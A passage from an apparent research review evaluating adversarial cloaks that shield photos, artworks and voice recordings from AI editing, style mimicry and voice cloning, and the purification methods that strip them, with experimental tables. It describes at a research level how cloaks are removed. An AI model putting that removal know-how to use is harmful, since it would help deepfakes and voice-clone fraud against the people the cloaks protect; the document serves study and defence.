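Pleimling and colleagues compared general models with three of other researchers' cloak-removal methods on pictures cloaked with Mist. One of these methods, INSIGHT (2024), starts from a camera photograph of the cloaked picture, which stands in for what a person sees. It then adjusts the picture until the generator's internal responses to the picture and the photograph match.

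The test used 19 Van Gogh paintings cloaked with Mist. The team cleaned them with INSIGHT or FLUX.1, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result, and used a separate model to classify the pictures it generated into 40 art styles. The right style was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1% of pictures with the cloak left in place, 48% after INSIGHT and 75% after FLUX.1. Even after FLUX.1, the right style was the first guess for only 4% of pictures.

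FLUX.1 clearly did better than INSIGHT, but without a figure for uncloaked paintings, we can't tell how close 75% is to full removal. Like the evaluation of IMPRESS, the test uses a painter whom generators can already imitate, and a bad imitation can still count as a success.

The other comparison, with noisy upscaling and LightShed, used photographs of cats. The team cloaked groups of five photographs with Mist, cleaned them, and used each group to teach a generator a new "word" for its subject. Fifteen people then compared the resulting pictures with ones based on uncloaked photographs. Three of them judged each pair, and the team used the majority verdict.

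| Treatment of the cloaked photographs | Pairs in which the picture from uncloaked photographs looked more realistic |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44% |
| LightShed | 90% |
| Noisy upscaling | 85% |
| FLUX.1 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 18% |

If people had no preference, the share would be about 50%. The first row therefore suggests that Mist hardly made the pictures less realistic even when nobody removed it, which is a problem for the study. Mist did make the pictures noisier in every pair. LightShed and noisy upscaling scored worse than doing nothing, so they seem to have damaged these small photographs. Pleimling's team conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist, but they had also changed the size of the pictures LightShed produces, which may have worsened its results.

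GPT-4o's pictures looked more realistic than those from uncloaked photographs, so it must have improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. In a second study with six people, its pictures also beat those from LightShed and noisy upscaling about 95% of the time. Each figure is based on at most 20 pairs. The results are decent evidence that GPT-4o gives an attacker good-looking pictures, but weak evidence about how well it removes a working cloak.

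### Does PhotoGuard disrupt editing in the first place?

PhotoGuard's developers offer two versions of their cloak. The simpler one targets the encoder, with a plain grey picture as the decoy. The editor then has little of the original to work with, but it can still follow the written request. When Salman and colleagues asked it to put the two men from the tennis match at a wedding, it still drew two men in wedding suits, although with visible flaws. The second version therefore targets the finished edit. If f is the whole editing process, it solves

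minimise over d: distance( f(x + d), grey ), subject to |d| ≤ e

With this cloak, the wedding suits disappeared too. Working backwards through every step of f takes more memory than the team's largest graphics card had, so they used only a few steps. In 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, edits of cloaked pictures matched the written requests less well than edits of uncloaked ones.

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found the opposite in a larger experiment on the same model. For each of more than 8,000 captioned photographs, a language model wrote one request for a small change and one for something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch instead of a girl entering a cabin. They edited each photograph with and without PhotoGuard's protection and used two automatic scores to measure how well the results matched the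 requests. They also tested changes of art style, adding Mist and Glaze to the comparison.

| Cloak and request | Edit matched the request at least as well with the cloak (first score) | Second score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard, small change | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, unrelated content | 62% | 68% |
| PhotoGuard, new art style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, new art style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, new art style | 54% | 57% |

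Tang's team attribute this to the noise the cloak adds to the compressed picture, because diffusion models replace noisy areas with new content guided by the request. Replacing PhotoGuard's cloak with random noise also improved the match on average, which supports their explanation.

The scores don't measure whether the original person is still in the picture, though. An editor that ignores the photograph and draws two perfect cats gets a high score. Someone who uploads a cloaked portrait mainly wants her face kept out of the fake, so she may be satisfied with an edit that follows the request but shows a stranger's face. The figures for Mist and Glaze are also barely above half. The study does show that these cloaks don't reliably stop an editor from following a request. That failure has nothing to do with later progress, since PhotoGuard was built for this same model.

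### Tests on newer editors

Salman and colleagues warned in 2023 that their cloaks might not work on future models. Two later studies tested PhotoGuard's encoder method on much newer open editors. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, and *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) used FIBO Edit and FLUX.2, the successor to the FLUX.1 models. Each study also proposed a new cloak. The table shows how often an AI judge considered the edit successful. The numbers in brackets are budgets, in steps out of 255.

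| Editor and pictures | No cloak | PhotoGuard, recomputed | The team's own cloak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82% | 78% (12) | 16% (12) |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body pictures | 82% | 82% (12) | 5% (12) |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80% | 82% (12) | 18% (12) |
| FIBO Edit, full-body pictures | 82% | 81% (12) | 56% (12) |
| FIBO Edit, general pictures | 71% | 50% (32) | 18% (16) |
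| FLUX.2, general pictures | 70% | 20% (12) | 2% (4) |

PhotoGuard's method did almost nothing on FLUX.1 Kontext but worked well on the newer FLUX.2 at the same budget. The two teams used different pictures and judges, so this isn't a controlled comparison, though human raters agreed with the AI judge about FLUX.2. Still, the results don't look like a steady decline in protection. Even where PhotoGuard failed to stop edits, it sometimes made the person harder to recognise. On the full-body pictures in FIBO Edit, a face recogniser's similarity score between original and edit fell from 0.84 to 0.46.

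The new cloaks target a feature of these editors called attention. While drawing each patch of the new picture, the editor divides a fixed amount of attention between its sources:

attention to the request + attention to the picture in progress + attention to the photograph = 1

*DeContext as Defense* (2025) introduced a cloak that reduces the share of the editor's attention going to the photograph. Abdel Magid and colleagues object that this leaves more attention for the request, so the editor can still draw the requested scene. Their cloak pushes the photograph's share towards 1, and the editor then tends to copy the photograph instead of changing it. In their comparison on FLUX.1 Kontext, with everything else equal, reducing the share lowered the success rate from 82% to 81%, while raising it lowered the rate to 5%. Grebe and colleagues' cloak spreads attention widely over the photograph,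 which makes it hard for the editor to pick out particular details.

So someone posting a picture today can still use a cloak to disrupt today's open editors. But both teams computed every cloak, including PhotoGuard's, on the editor they were testing, so their results don't show how an editor like FLUX.2 would handle a picture cloaked in 2023. The cloak from Grebe's team did work on four other versions of FLUX.2, where edits succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time, but those versions are closely related to the one used to compute the cloak. Cropping or ordinary compression could weaken this cloak substantially. *DiE-VL* (2026) tries to make cloaks less dependent on one editor by computing them on a separate model that interprets pictures and text.

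### Better models, or just different ones?

Zhao and colleagues attribute removal mainly to the difference between the attacker's model and the surrogate, rather than to the quality of the attacker's model. They adapted an editor with a different design from the usual surrogates to rebuild cloaked pictures, training it only on public data. They tested it on six cloaks, including PhotoGuard and Mist, with 2,100 edits. Rebuilding the cloaked pictures before editing them cut the average squared difference between their edits and those of clean pictures by half to three quarters.

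On this account, an attacker needs a model that differs enough from the surrogate, and an older one could work just as well. Progress would still help attackers by supplying new designs, but the best model wouldn't necessarily be the best at removing cloaks. One of the watermark tests fits this account, since the older Stable Diffusion XL removed the mark completely, while both open models from 2024 left some of it.

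The UnGANable results don't fit so well. That cloak's surrogate was a small image-recognition network that differed greatly from all four open models, yet the two newer models recovered more faces. Something about the newer models must have helped, whether their encoders, their training data or the way they remove noise. Pleimling's team can't separate these effects, because all three differed between the older and newer models.

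Two years of progress in open models gained attackers 11 to 18 percentage points against faces protected by UnGANable, while plain smoothing gained them about 60. The trend is real, but the evidence for it comes from one cloak and four models, and the most advanced model in the study added little to it.

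## Do voice cloaks hold up any better?

Smoothing a picture recovered most of the faces that UnGANable had protected. Comparable filters do little against voice cloaks, partly because they also remove detail that a cloning system needs. But *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for purifying speech that restored most of the clones that three voice cloaks had blocked. Some newer cloning systems can copy a cloaked voice without purifying it first.

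### From a few seconds of speech to a clone

A cloning system takes two inputs, the words and the voice. A text-to-speech system gets the words from written text, while a voice conversion system gets them from a recording of someone else. For the voice, a network called a speaker encoder turns a short sample of the target speaker into an embedding, which captures what is typical of the voice regardless of what the person is saying. Another network combines the embedding with the words to make a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A third network turns the spectrogram into sound.

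Many current systems can clone a voice without any training on the speaker. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested how sample length affects open cloning systems. The clones became much more similar to the speaker as the sample grew from a few seconds to about 8 to 12 seconds, and only slightly more similar after that. So a sentence or two is enough, whereas mimicking an artist's style takes about 20 artworks.

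A voice cloak changes the sample so that the encoder produces the embedding of a different voice. Huang and colleagues introduced this idea, and most later tools follow it. As with faces, it helps to use a decoy, so *Silence-the-Mimic* pulls the embedding towards the fifth most distant voice among 100 stored speakers. When the cloak only pushed the embedding away from the original, the protected recordings sounded clearly worse for three of the four cloning systems tested.

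### Hiding the change from the ear

VoiceGuard, a cloak from 2023, uses a hearing model to hide its changes. The model estimates, for each moment and frequency, how loud an added sound can be before people notice it. This limit depends on masking, an effect in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear.

Silence-the-Mimic uses the hearing model to strictly limit how the cloak can change a recording. If the recording's level at some moment and frequency is below the masking level there, people can't hear that part anyway, so the cloak may set it to any level up to the masking level. If the recording's level is above the masking level, the cloak may change it only by a small fixed amount.

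Older tools instead penalise audible changes and search for a balance between protection and sound quality, which can take thousands of steps. On the same data-centre graphics card, Silence-the-Mimic took about 2 seconds per recording on average, AntiFake about 45 and VoiceGuard about 80.

Newer cloaks are often compared with AntiFake, also from 2023, which uses four speaker encoders as surrogates. Its results depend heavily on how much weight it gives to sound quality. In the Silence-the-Mimic tests, one version of AntiFake blocked at least 95% of clones according to one verification program, but software rated the protected recordings only 1.1 to 2.0 on a five-point quality scale. Another version scored 3.0 to 3.6 for quality but blocked 51% to 77% of clones.

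### Software and listeners

Like Huang's team, later researchers judge success using both speaker-verification software and human listeners, since cloned voices can be used to fool either. Fan's team mention clones that passed voice checks at banks and government agencies, and a call in which scammers impersonated a finance chief and tricked an employee into transferring $25 million.

A cloak has to make clones fail with both verification software and human listeners, while the attacker usually needs to fool only one of them. Measured protection also depends on which verification program is used. When Silence-the-Mimic protected recordings against the cloning system GPT-SoVITS, one program rejected 96% of the clones and another only 69% of the same clones.

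### De-AntiFake's test of three cloaks

The attacker in Fan and colleagues' study has a few public recordings of the speaker, all cloaked, and can't record the speaker directly. The attacker doesn't know which tool cloaked the recordings, but may hear faint artefacts or get a poor first clone, and so cleans the recordings before trying again. The protector knows which cloning system the attacker will use, with two exceptions for AntiFake. People who post recordings don't normally know this.

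The team used five sentences from each of 25 speakers and cloned the voices with three text-to-speech systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise) and three voice conversion systems (DiffVC, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC). They tested Huang's cloak, VoiceGuard and AntiFake. Huang's cloak and VoiceGuard failed on SeedVC, so their averages cover only the other five systems. The table shows the share of clones that each of two verification programs accepted as the real speaker.

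| What the attacker did | Huang's cloak | VoiceGuard | AntiFake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11% and 11% | 4% and 4% | 15% and 16% |
| Best older purification, AudioPure | 73% and 78% | 66% and 71% | 40% and 45% |
| De-AntiFake's method | 75% and 86% | 72% and 83% | 66% and 76% |

Judging by the detailed percentages, the team appears to have counted, for each program, only the clones that program had accepted before cloaking. If so, removing the cloak completely would score 100%, and even the best removal method fell well short of that. AntiFake held up best, with 24% to 34% of clones still failing after purification. That may not help the speaker much, because an attacker with several recordings can make several clones and keep the best.

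Simple filters, such as those that remove high frequencies or reduce the recording's precision, were far less effective. The best one raised the share of clones accepted to only about a quarter overall. Fan's team suggest that such filters can't separate the cloak from the features of the voice.

*TTS-Guard* (2026) supports the result for AntiFake. The paper proposes a way for developers to prove they own a speech model, and uses AntiFake for comparison. AntiFake's protection rate fell from 97% to 41% when the attacker used De-AntiFake's purification.

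Fan's team also asked 20 people to compare clones with real recordings, 40 pairs each. Clones made after the new purification sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from cloaked recordings or from recordings cleaned with older methods, so removing the cloak makes a difference that people can hear. But the 800 answers are too few to rank the three cloaks, because they are spread across clean, cloaked and differently purified speech, with a random cloak and cloning system for each sample.

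### Why the older methods blurred the voice

AudioPure applies diffusion purification to sound, using a model trained on speech. If it adds enough noise to mask the cloak, the model has to fill in so much detail that the result is closer to an average voice. Fan's team found that purification moved different speakers' embeddings closer together and moved each recording's embedding further from that of its clean original. The purified recordings also sounded muffled.

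Researchers had developed these methods to protect software that sorts speech into categories, such as spoken commands. The word "stop" is still recognisable after losing much of its fine detail, but a cloning system needs that detail to imitate the speaker.

De-AntiFake therefore adds a second stage to repair the damage done by the first. The team trained it on clean recordings paired with their purified versions, so it learned to turn a purified recording back into the original. This also works on cloaked speech because, after the first stage, clean and cloaked recordings look much alike to a cloning system.

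De-AntiFake needs no examples of the cloak, whereas LightShed had to be trained on pictures altered by the cloaking tools. So keeping a voice-cloaking tool private, or adding a secret random component to each user's cloak, would probably do little against De-AntiFake.

The second stage also uses the text of the recording. Software identifies which speech sound occurs at each moment and gives the repair model an average spectrogram for that sound. The model can then restore the general shape of, say, an "s", and take the speaker's own features from the recording. A voice cloak barely disturbs the information about speech sounds, because it changes the apparent speaker and leaves the words intact.

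| Version of the method | Clones accepted by the two programs |
| --- | --- |
| First stage only | 60% and 65% |
| Second stage only | 35% and 37% |
| Both stages, without speech sounds | 70% and 79% |
| Both stages, with speech sounds | 71% and 82% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to repair the blur, and using the speech sounds added only 2 to 3 percentage points. The method also seems to work across languages. In a small test on Russian speech, with the second stage trained on English, acceptance rose from 21% with the cloak in place to 93% after the first stage and 98% after both.

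AudioPure came out in 2023, the same year as VoiceGuard and AntiFake. So, as with noisy upscaling and Glaze, much of this weakness didn't depend on a later generation of AI.

### If the protector knows the purification method

A protector who knew the attacker's purification method could compute a cloak meant to survive it. Fan's team tried this with Huang's cloak and DiffVC. The exact calculation works backwards through every step of both diffusion models, which takes too much memory. PhotoGuard's developers had the same problem. Fan's team instead used two approximations. The first applied the full purification but calculated each change to the cloak as if purification left the recording unchanged. The second worked backwards exactly, but only through the first stage.

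With the first approximation, verification software still accepted more than 80% of the clones, even when the search averaged over many random runs of the purification. It accepted 94% in the main test with the same cloak and cloning system, so knowing the purification method helped the protector a little at best. A better calculation might help more, as the team point out that researchers have defeated diffusion purification for small images with methods that might be adapted to speech. But even a successful cloak of this kind would work against one known purification method, and the attacker can pick another after the recording is public.

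### Newer cloning systems

OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC are the newest of the six systems in Fan's study, and their encoders weren't among the four that AntiFake uses. Without any purification, verification software accepted 33% to 46% of the clones they made from AntiFake-protected recordings, compared with at most 6% for the other four systems. Someone who knew nothing about cloaks could therefore have defeated AntiFake that often just by using one of the two newer systems.

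Huang's cloak and VoiceGuard also failed against SeedVC, even when the team computed them on SeedVC itself. SeedVC takes information about the voice from both the spectrogram and the embedding, but these cloaks target only the embedding.

*SafeSpeech* (2025) instead spoils training, using a cloak computed to disrupt how a surrogate text-to-speech model learns. The paper reports the best protection so far, good transfer to other models, and resistance to adaptive attackers. Jin and colleagues tested their own implementation of SafeSpeech on newer systems that clone voices without training. On the same systems, they tested Enkidu (2025), which gives each speaker one reusable pattern; POP, an earlier cloak that spoils training; and plain random noise for comparison.

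For three developers, the benchmark includes both an earlier and a later system. The table shows the share of each system's clones that verification software accepted, with the earlier system first.

| Systems | Random noise | SafeSpeech | Enkidu | POP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FishSpeech, Fish Audio S2 | 45%, 74% | 47%, 68% | 67%, 83% | 0%, 92% |
| MOSS-TTSD v0.7, MOSS-TTS v1.5 | 48%, 68% | 47%, 69% | 65%, 81% | 4%, 89% |
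| Higgs Audio, Higgs TTS 3 | 56%, 74% | 54%, 86% | 81%, 87% | 89%, 90% |

The later system did better against the cloaks in every case, though only slightly with POP on the Higgs systems. POP made FishSpeech produce speech with none of the right words, but it hardly affected Fish Audio S2. Part of the change may come from better cloning in general, since MOSS-TTS v1.5 also imitates uncloaked voices better than MOSS-TTSD does. The two Higgs systems imitate uncloaked voices equally well. But the scores for Higgs TTS 3 barely differed between cloaks, and in another test they didn't change at all with the loudness of a second speaker, so something about the test setup may have helped it.

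Random noise often protected recordings about as well as SafeSpeech did, although the noise had to be about twice as strong as the cloak. The cloak was still clearly audible. At the tested strength, it had about a ninth of the power of the speech, and software rated the protected recordings 1.5 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for random noise. SafeSpeech and POP would probably do better against an attacker who trains a model on the recordings, which is what they were made for.

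Jin's team also ran a general-purpose noise remover on recordings protected with SPEC, the core method of SafeSpeech. The recordings then sounded much better (rated 3.2 instead of 1.4) but less like the real speaker (a similarity of 0.51 instead of 0.59). Clones made from them were still worse than clones of clean speech. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) reported a similar result for perturbations meant to stop software from identifying the speaker in an anonymised recording. Most purification methods weakened the perturbation but also distorted the speech. One removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect, unless the perturbation budget was large.

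Some newer cloaks are designed to resist this kind of cleaning. *RoVo* (2025) alters a model's internal representation of the speech instead of the sound wave, so that noise-removal software is less likely to remove the change. Fan's team suggest the same approach but didn't test RoVo. *CloneShield* (2025) computes one pattern for a group of recordings and then adjusts it to each one, mainly to make the change harder to hear.

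### A current commercial service

Silence-the-Mimic includes a test on ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service whose model is secret. The cloaks were made using three older open systems. Verification software rejected 71.5% of the clones from recordings protected with Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8% of those protected with AntiFake. AntiFake protected better, but its recordings scored only 2.3 for quality, compared with 3.4 for the newer Silence-the-Mimic.

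This is a better result than Fawkes and other face cloaks achieved on commercial services in 2025. But the paper reports no rejection rate for clones of uncloaked recordings, so some clones of the cloaked recordings might have failed even without the cloak. It also includes no listening test. The ElevenLabs test used recordings that hadn't been purified, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker purified them before uploading.

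Silence-the-Mimic tested four ways of cleaning protected recordings on FreeVC, an open cloning system, and at least 91% of clones still failed verification. All four were simple operations, such as filtering out some frequencies, of the kind that Fan's team had found to be weak. The paper cites De-AntiFake's method, which was already public, but doesn't test it.

### Phone lines, noise and other people's recordings

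One of the FreeVC tests kept only the lower frequencies, much as an ordinary phone line does, and 96% of clones still failed, down from 99%. *SceneGuard* (2025), however, argues that MP3 compression and noise removal can considerably weaken inaudible cloaks in general. In its tests, noise removal raised the similarity between clone and speaker from 0.20 to 0.28, which is still low.

Jin's team sent the finished clones, rather than the cloaked recordings, through a simulated phone line, which made the clones sound noticeably worse. The lower quality could help a scammer, because people expect a voice on the phone to sound a little off.

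SceneGuard adds audible background noise that fits the scene. This noise is harder to remove without damaging the speech, but it may have to be loud. When Jin's team mixed a second speaker into the samples at a tenth of the target speaker's power, two strong systems, CosyVoice 2 and Qwen3-TTS, made clones about as similar to the target as they did from clean samples. The clones became much less similar only when the second speaker was at least as loud as the target.

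Customers want to clone voices from ordinary phone recordings, so developers have good reason to build systems that can cope with noise. *Degrading Voice* (2025), a survey of voice conversion, describes how they filter out disturbances beforehand or include them in the training data. Either method can also make a system more resistant to cloaks, even if nobody intended that. Photographs usually contain much less noise, so developers of image models have less reason to take these steps.

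Voice cloning needs only a short sample, which is probably the biggest practical difference from images. Even if the woman with the portrait cloaks all her videos, someone can clone her voice from ten clean seconds of a friend's birthday video. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) assumes that an attacker may also record someone secretly in public, or already have private recordings of someone they know. The usual tests of voice cloaks cover none of these cases. A new cloak also comes too late for anyone with an old podcast or a few interviews online, as it does for people with old photographs.

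The evidence on voices is also thinner than on images. Most of the results reported here come from software rather than human listeners, and the only listening test of purification had 20 participants. Fan's 25 speakers read aloud from books, so their speech was cleaner and more regular than the speech in most videos. No study has tested one set of cloaked recordings against several years of cloning systems, as Radiya-Dixit's team did with perturbed photographs. Jin's three pairs of systems are therefore the closest available evidence of protection declining over time.

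### Singing and music

A fake cover of a song combines the melody and words from one recording with the voice from another. A singer may object to either use, so *SongBsAb* (2024) computes a cloak meant to spoil the cover whether the recording is used for its melody and words or for its voice. A speech cloak protects only the voice. The backing track helps hide the cloak by masking more of the added sound than a voice alone would.

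The other difficulty is that a cover maker may want only the vocals and use separate software to remove the backing track, so the cloak would have to survive that step as well. De-AntiFake tested only speech, and its results don't carry over directly to singing, because an average "s" or "a" from speech is a poorer guide to a note that a singer holds for several seconds. Instrumental music has no speaker embedding to shift, so a tool for composers would have to spoil training or target some other part of a music generator.

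## Can a cloak be made to last, and is a temporary one worth using?

Most failures so far happened because the attacker's model differed too much from the surrogate or because the attacker cleaned the file before using it. Newer cloaks have made some progress on both problems, but like earlier ones, they could be tested only on models that already existed.

Cloaks also have a limit that better design can't remove. People must still be able to recognise the face in a cloaked portrait, so the file still contains the information needed to recognise it. A model that processed images exactly as people do would ignore any change that people can't see. Cloaks work because no current model does this. Researchers have known about this difference between models and people since 2013 without eliminating it, and it may last much longer. But an attacker only needs one model that ignores the particular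 change in the file, or one cleaning method that removes it.

### Hiding the cloak in coarser detail

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, ask what a cloak would have to look like to survive any purification method. A purifier moves a picture towards what clean pictures usually look like. If the cloaked picture is less natural than the original, this can move it back towards the original. So the cloaked version should look natural to software as well as to people.

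Most cloaks don't. In natural photographs, the power of a pattern falls roughly with the square of how fine it is, so detail ten times finer carries about a hundredth of the power. Existing cloaks add a lot of very fine detail, which people overlook but software can easily measure. BlurGuard therefore blurs the cloak, by a different amount in each region of the picture. It first chooses the amounts that keep the picture's balance of coarse and fine detail close to the original's, and then solves

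minimise over d: L( x + blur(d) ) + 10 × gap( x + blur(d), x ), subject to |d| ≤ e

Here L is low when the cloak misleads the encoder, as in PhotoGuard. The gap is the largest difference between the two pictures at any level of detail.

The earlier linear example shows why a coarse cloak tends to be weaker. In that example, a model added up 10,000 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a cloak that changed each input by 0.03 shifted the score by 3.0. If the cloak must instead change all the inputs in each block of 16 neighbours by the same amount, and the signs of the weights within a block are unrelated, most of the effects cancel. On average, each block then shifts the score only as much as about 3.1 inputs did before, so the total shift falls to 3.0 × 3.1/16, or about 0.6. Real networks respond more to coarse structure than this model does, but making a cloak coarse still weakens it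 somewhat.

Kim's team tested BlurGuard on 80 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model they had used to compute the protection. Their attacker could choose from seven cleaning methods, including noisy upscaling and IMPRESS, and used whichever left the least protection on each picture. The table uses the same kind of score as the PhotoGuard tests, with higher numbers meaning more disruption.

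| Cloak | Before cleaning | After the best cleaning | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect after cleaning mainly because that effect was much smaller to begin with. On uncleaned pictures, the older cloaks disrupted edits far more, and after cleaning BlurGuard was only about 10% ahead of AdvDM. The idea worked better when combined with Mist's method of misleading the generator, where it raised the score after cleaning from 91 to 138. It barely improved transfer to another model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, BlurGuard scored 153 and AdvDM 151.

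Pleimling and colleagues also recommend coarser changes, because a watermark called VINE that uses them showed some promise against their image models. But trimming 0.7% of the picture destroyed that watermark, so resistance to one kind of processing doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

### Turning the generator's randomness against it

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report some of the best recent results in *VOID*. They examined 24 existing cloaks and found that, after the encoder compressed a cloaked picture, it was still much closer to the original than to the decoy. The generator then treated the cloak as noise and removed it.

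VOID uses no decoy. The encoders in these generators produce an average μ and a spread σ for each number in the compressed picture, and the generator then draws the number at random:

z = μ + σ × n, where n is random noise

Most cloaks try to shift μ. Qiu's team used five encoders to measure how strongly μ and σ can respond to a small change in the picture. The figure was about 6.5 for σ and about 0.8 for μ, where a value below 1 means the encoder tends to shrink the change. VOID therefore makes σ as large as possible, which fills the compressed picture with noise. It also weakens the signal that lets the written request guide the generator. To keep the cloak hard to see, VOID changes only the half of the picture where people are least likely to notice changes.

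The team computed VOID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, half of BlurGuard's. Across six ways of imitating or editing pictures and five collections, it averaged 365 on the same kind of score, compared with 113 for the best older cloak. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and two other relatives of the surrogate, it stayed at 300 or above. The FLUX models have a different design, and there the effect was much smaller:

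| Generator | Random noise | Better of two older cloaks | VOID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8 | 28 | 105 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 11 | 20 | 87 |

VOID clearly transfers better than the older cloaks. It turned Stable Diffusion's pictures into noise, but on FLUX it distorted the content and produced the wrong colours. Qiu's team consider the FLUX pictures unusable, judging from examples and automatic scores, but a distorted fake of a recognisable person can still do harm. Both FLUX models were already available when the team ran the tests, so the results concern a different design rather than a later one.

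VOID held up fairly well against cleaning. For one common editing method on Stable Diffusion, the score fell from 299 to between 113 and 205, depending on the cleaning method. In a harder test, the attacker retrained the whole editor, including its encoder, to undo VOID. This took about two hours on a data-centre graphics card, and the pictures remained severely blurred. Two hours is not much for a determined attacker, so the blur is better evidence for VOID than the time the attack took. But neither Qiu's nor Kim's main tests include a network trained on pairs of clean and cloaked pictures, the approach that worked for LightShed.

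Qiu's team also computed VOID on two surrogates, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The average score for edits rose from 307 to 363 on two generators that weren't surrogates. This supports using several surrogates, but all four models are closely related. Protectors can now include FLUX as a surrogate, and probably should, but designs that don't exist yet can't be included.

### Designing against a known remover

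Fan's team had little success with a voice cloak computed to survive a known purification method. Pleimling's team tried the same idea with UnGANable, the cloak against face manipulation. After each step of the search for a cloak, they cleaned the picture with Stable Diffusion XL and continued from the result. They tried this on 17 faces after removing the ordinary cloak.

Only about three of the 17 new cloaks survived cleaning. UnGANable's measure of success normally rises throughout the search, but here it barely improved and levelled off after four steps. The same approach also failed with SIREN, a tracing mark.

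The team conclude that it is hard to build a cloak that resists these models. Their test is too small to show that it's impossible, because a search can get stuck even when a good solution exists. Qiu's team had more success against removers. They applied the core of VOID to two systems that use a diffusion model to clean pictures before a classifier sees them. With standard adversarial examples, the classifier still got about 75% of the pictures right after cleaning. With VOID's changes, it got about 0.1% right, which is no better than guessing.

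So a protector can sometimes defeat a remover by exploiting the way it works, but the attacker can still switch to another.

### What a guarantee covers

A mathematical guarantee would be more reassuring than any number of tests, if it covered every model that an attacker might train. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, offer what they believe is the first guarantee for cloaks that spoil training. It works as follows:

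1. Train a network on the cloaked pictures. This is the surrogate, and w stands for all its weights.
2. Make 1,000 copies and add random noise of strength s to every weight.
3. Measure how accurately each copy classifies clean pictures.
4. Rank the copies and read off the accuracy near the top, at the position Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/s ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into the share of cases below that point. The team set q to 0.9. With r = 1.0 and s = 0.8, the position is 99.4%, so the result is roughly the highest accuracy among the lowest-scoring 994 of the 1,000 copies, with a small allowance for sampling error.

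The guarantee covers any network made by moving the surrogate's weights a total distance of up to r in any direction and adding random noise of strength s. With a probability of at least 90%, such a network will be no more accurate on clean pictures than the certified limit. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 13.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Attackers train their weights rather than picking them at random, and the guarantee doesn't cover whatever weights training produces. When Wang's team trained an ordinary network on their cloaked pictures, its accuracy was 11.6%. After further training on 10,000 clean pictures, it reached 72.4%, compared with 78.6% for a network first trained on pictures with an older cloak. Most of the recovery required only a small change in the weights. Ten thousand clean pictures might be enough to train a decent classifier without any cloaked ones, but the result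 still shows how far above the certified limit an ordinary attacker can end up.

Other assumptions make the guarantee less useful to someone posting a portrait:

- The team demonstrated it only for classification, so it doesn't cover style mimicry, image editing or voice cloning.
- Most of the training set has to be cloaked. Wang's team even count it as an advantage that a few of their cloaked files in a clean set do no damage, because authorised users can still train on it.
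- All pictures in a class carry the same change, and attackers must not find out what it is. Anyone with clean and cloaked versions of one picture could work it out for the whole class.
- It doesn't cover an attacker who purifies the pictures before training.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims for a guarantee that holds "regardless of the training algorithm". It uses the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If pictures of two classes truly overlapped, no training method could separate them.

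People can still classify the cloaked pictures. If viewers recognise 95% of them correctly, a rule with a 5% error rate exists, so the true Bayes error is at most 5%. The method raises an estimate of the Bayes error, which may well make training harder in practice. But no cloak that leaves pictures recognisable to people can make them unlearnable for every possible model.

### Asking developers to keep old cloaks working

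Salman and colleagues proposed a different solution in the PhotoGuard paper. Developers of image generators would offer a service that cloaks people's pictures against the developers' own models. When they trained a new model, they would build in the existing cloaks as backdoors, which are patterns that trigger a response the model was trained to give. A portrait cloaked in 2026 would then still disrupt the developer's 2031 model.

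This would remove the protector's disadvantage, which is that the person who computes a cloak normally has no influence on later models. Here the same company would make both the cloak and the later models. Salman's team think policy would have to encourage or compel developers to take part, and they didn't test the idea in an experiment.

For a backdoor to keep cloaks working, each new model would have to respond to cloaks made for all earlier models, even after compression or cropping, without reacting to ordinary pictures. Every developer whose model is good enough for misuse would have to take part, since an attacker could use any other model to edit the picture or remove the cloak. Open models are a particular problem because users can keep old versions, and retraining new ones might erase the backdoor.

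The proposal is more realistic for services that run the model on their own computers and receive every uploaded picture. But such a service could detect the pattern and refuse the request instead of producing a spoiled edit. The cloak would then work as a signal, and it would protect the picture because the company had agreed to obey it.

### The comparison with antivirus software

None of these proposals gives someone who posts a picture today good reason to expect ten years of protection. Glaze's developers disagree with Hönig and colleagues, who broke the tool, mainly about whether shorter protection is worth having.

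The Glaze Project compares Glaze to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though none can promise to stop future attacks. Artists suffer harm every day, and a tool that prevents some of it does some good even if somebody breaks it later. On their website, the developers describe lost commissions, poor imitations that damage an artist's reputation, and young people who give up on an artistic career. They present Glaze as protection until laws and regulations take effect. They believe most artists understand this is a continuing struggle and will update their tools and re-cloak their pictures.

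The developers also say that the critics consider imperfect protection worse than none. Hönig's paper warns more narrowly that an insecure tool *may* persuade artists to release work they would otherwise have kept back, which could leave those artists worse off than if they had no tool.

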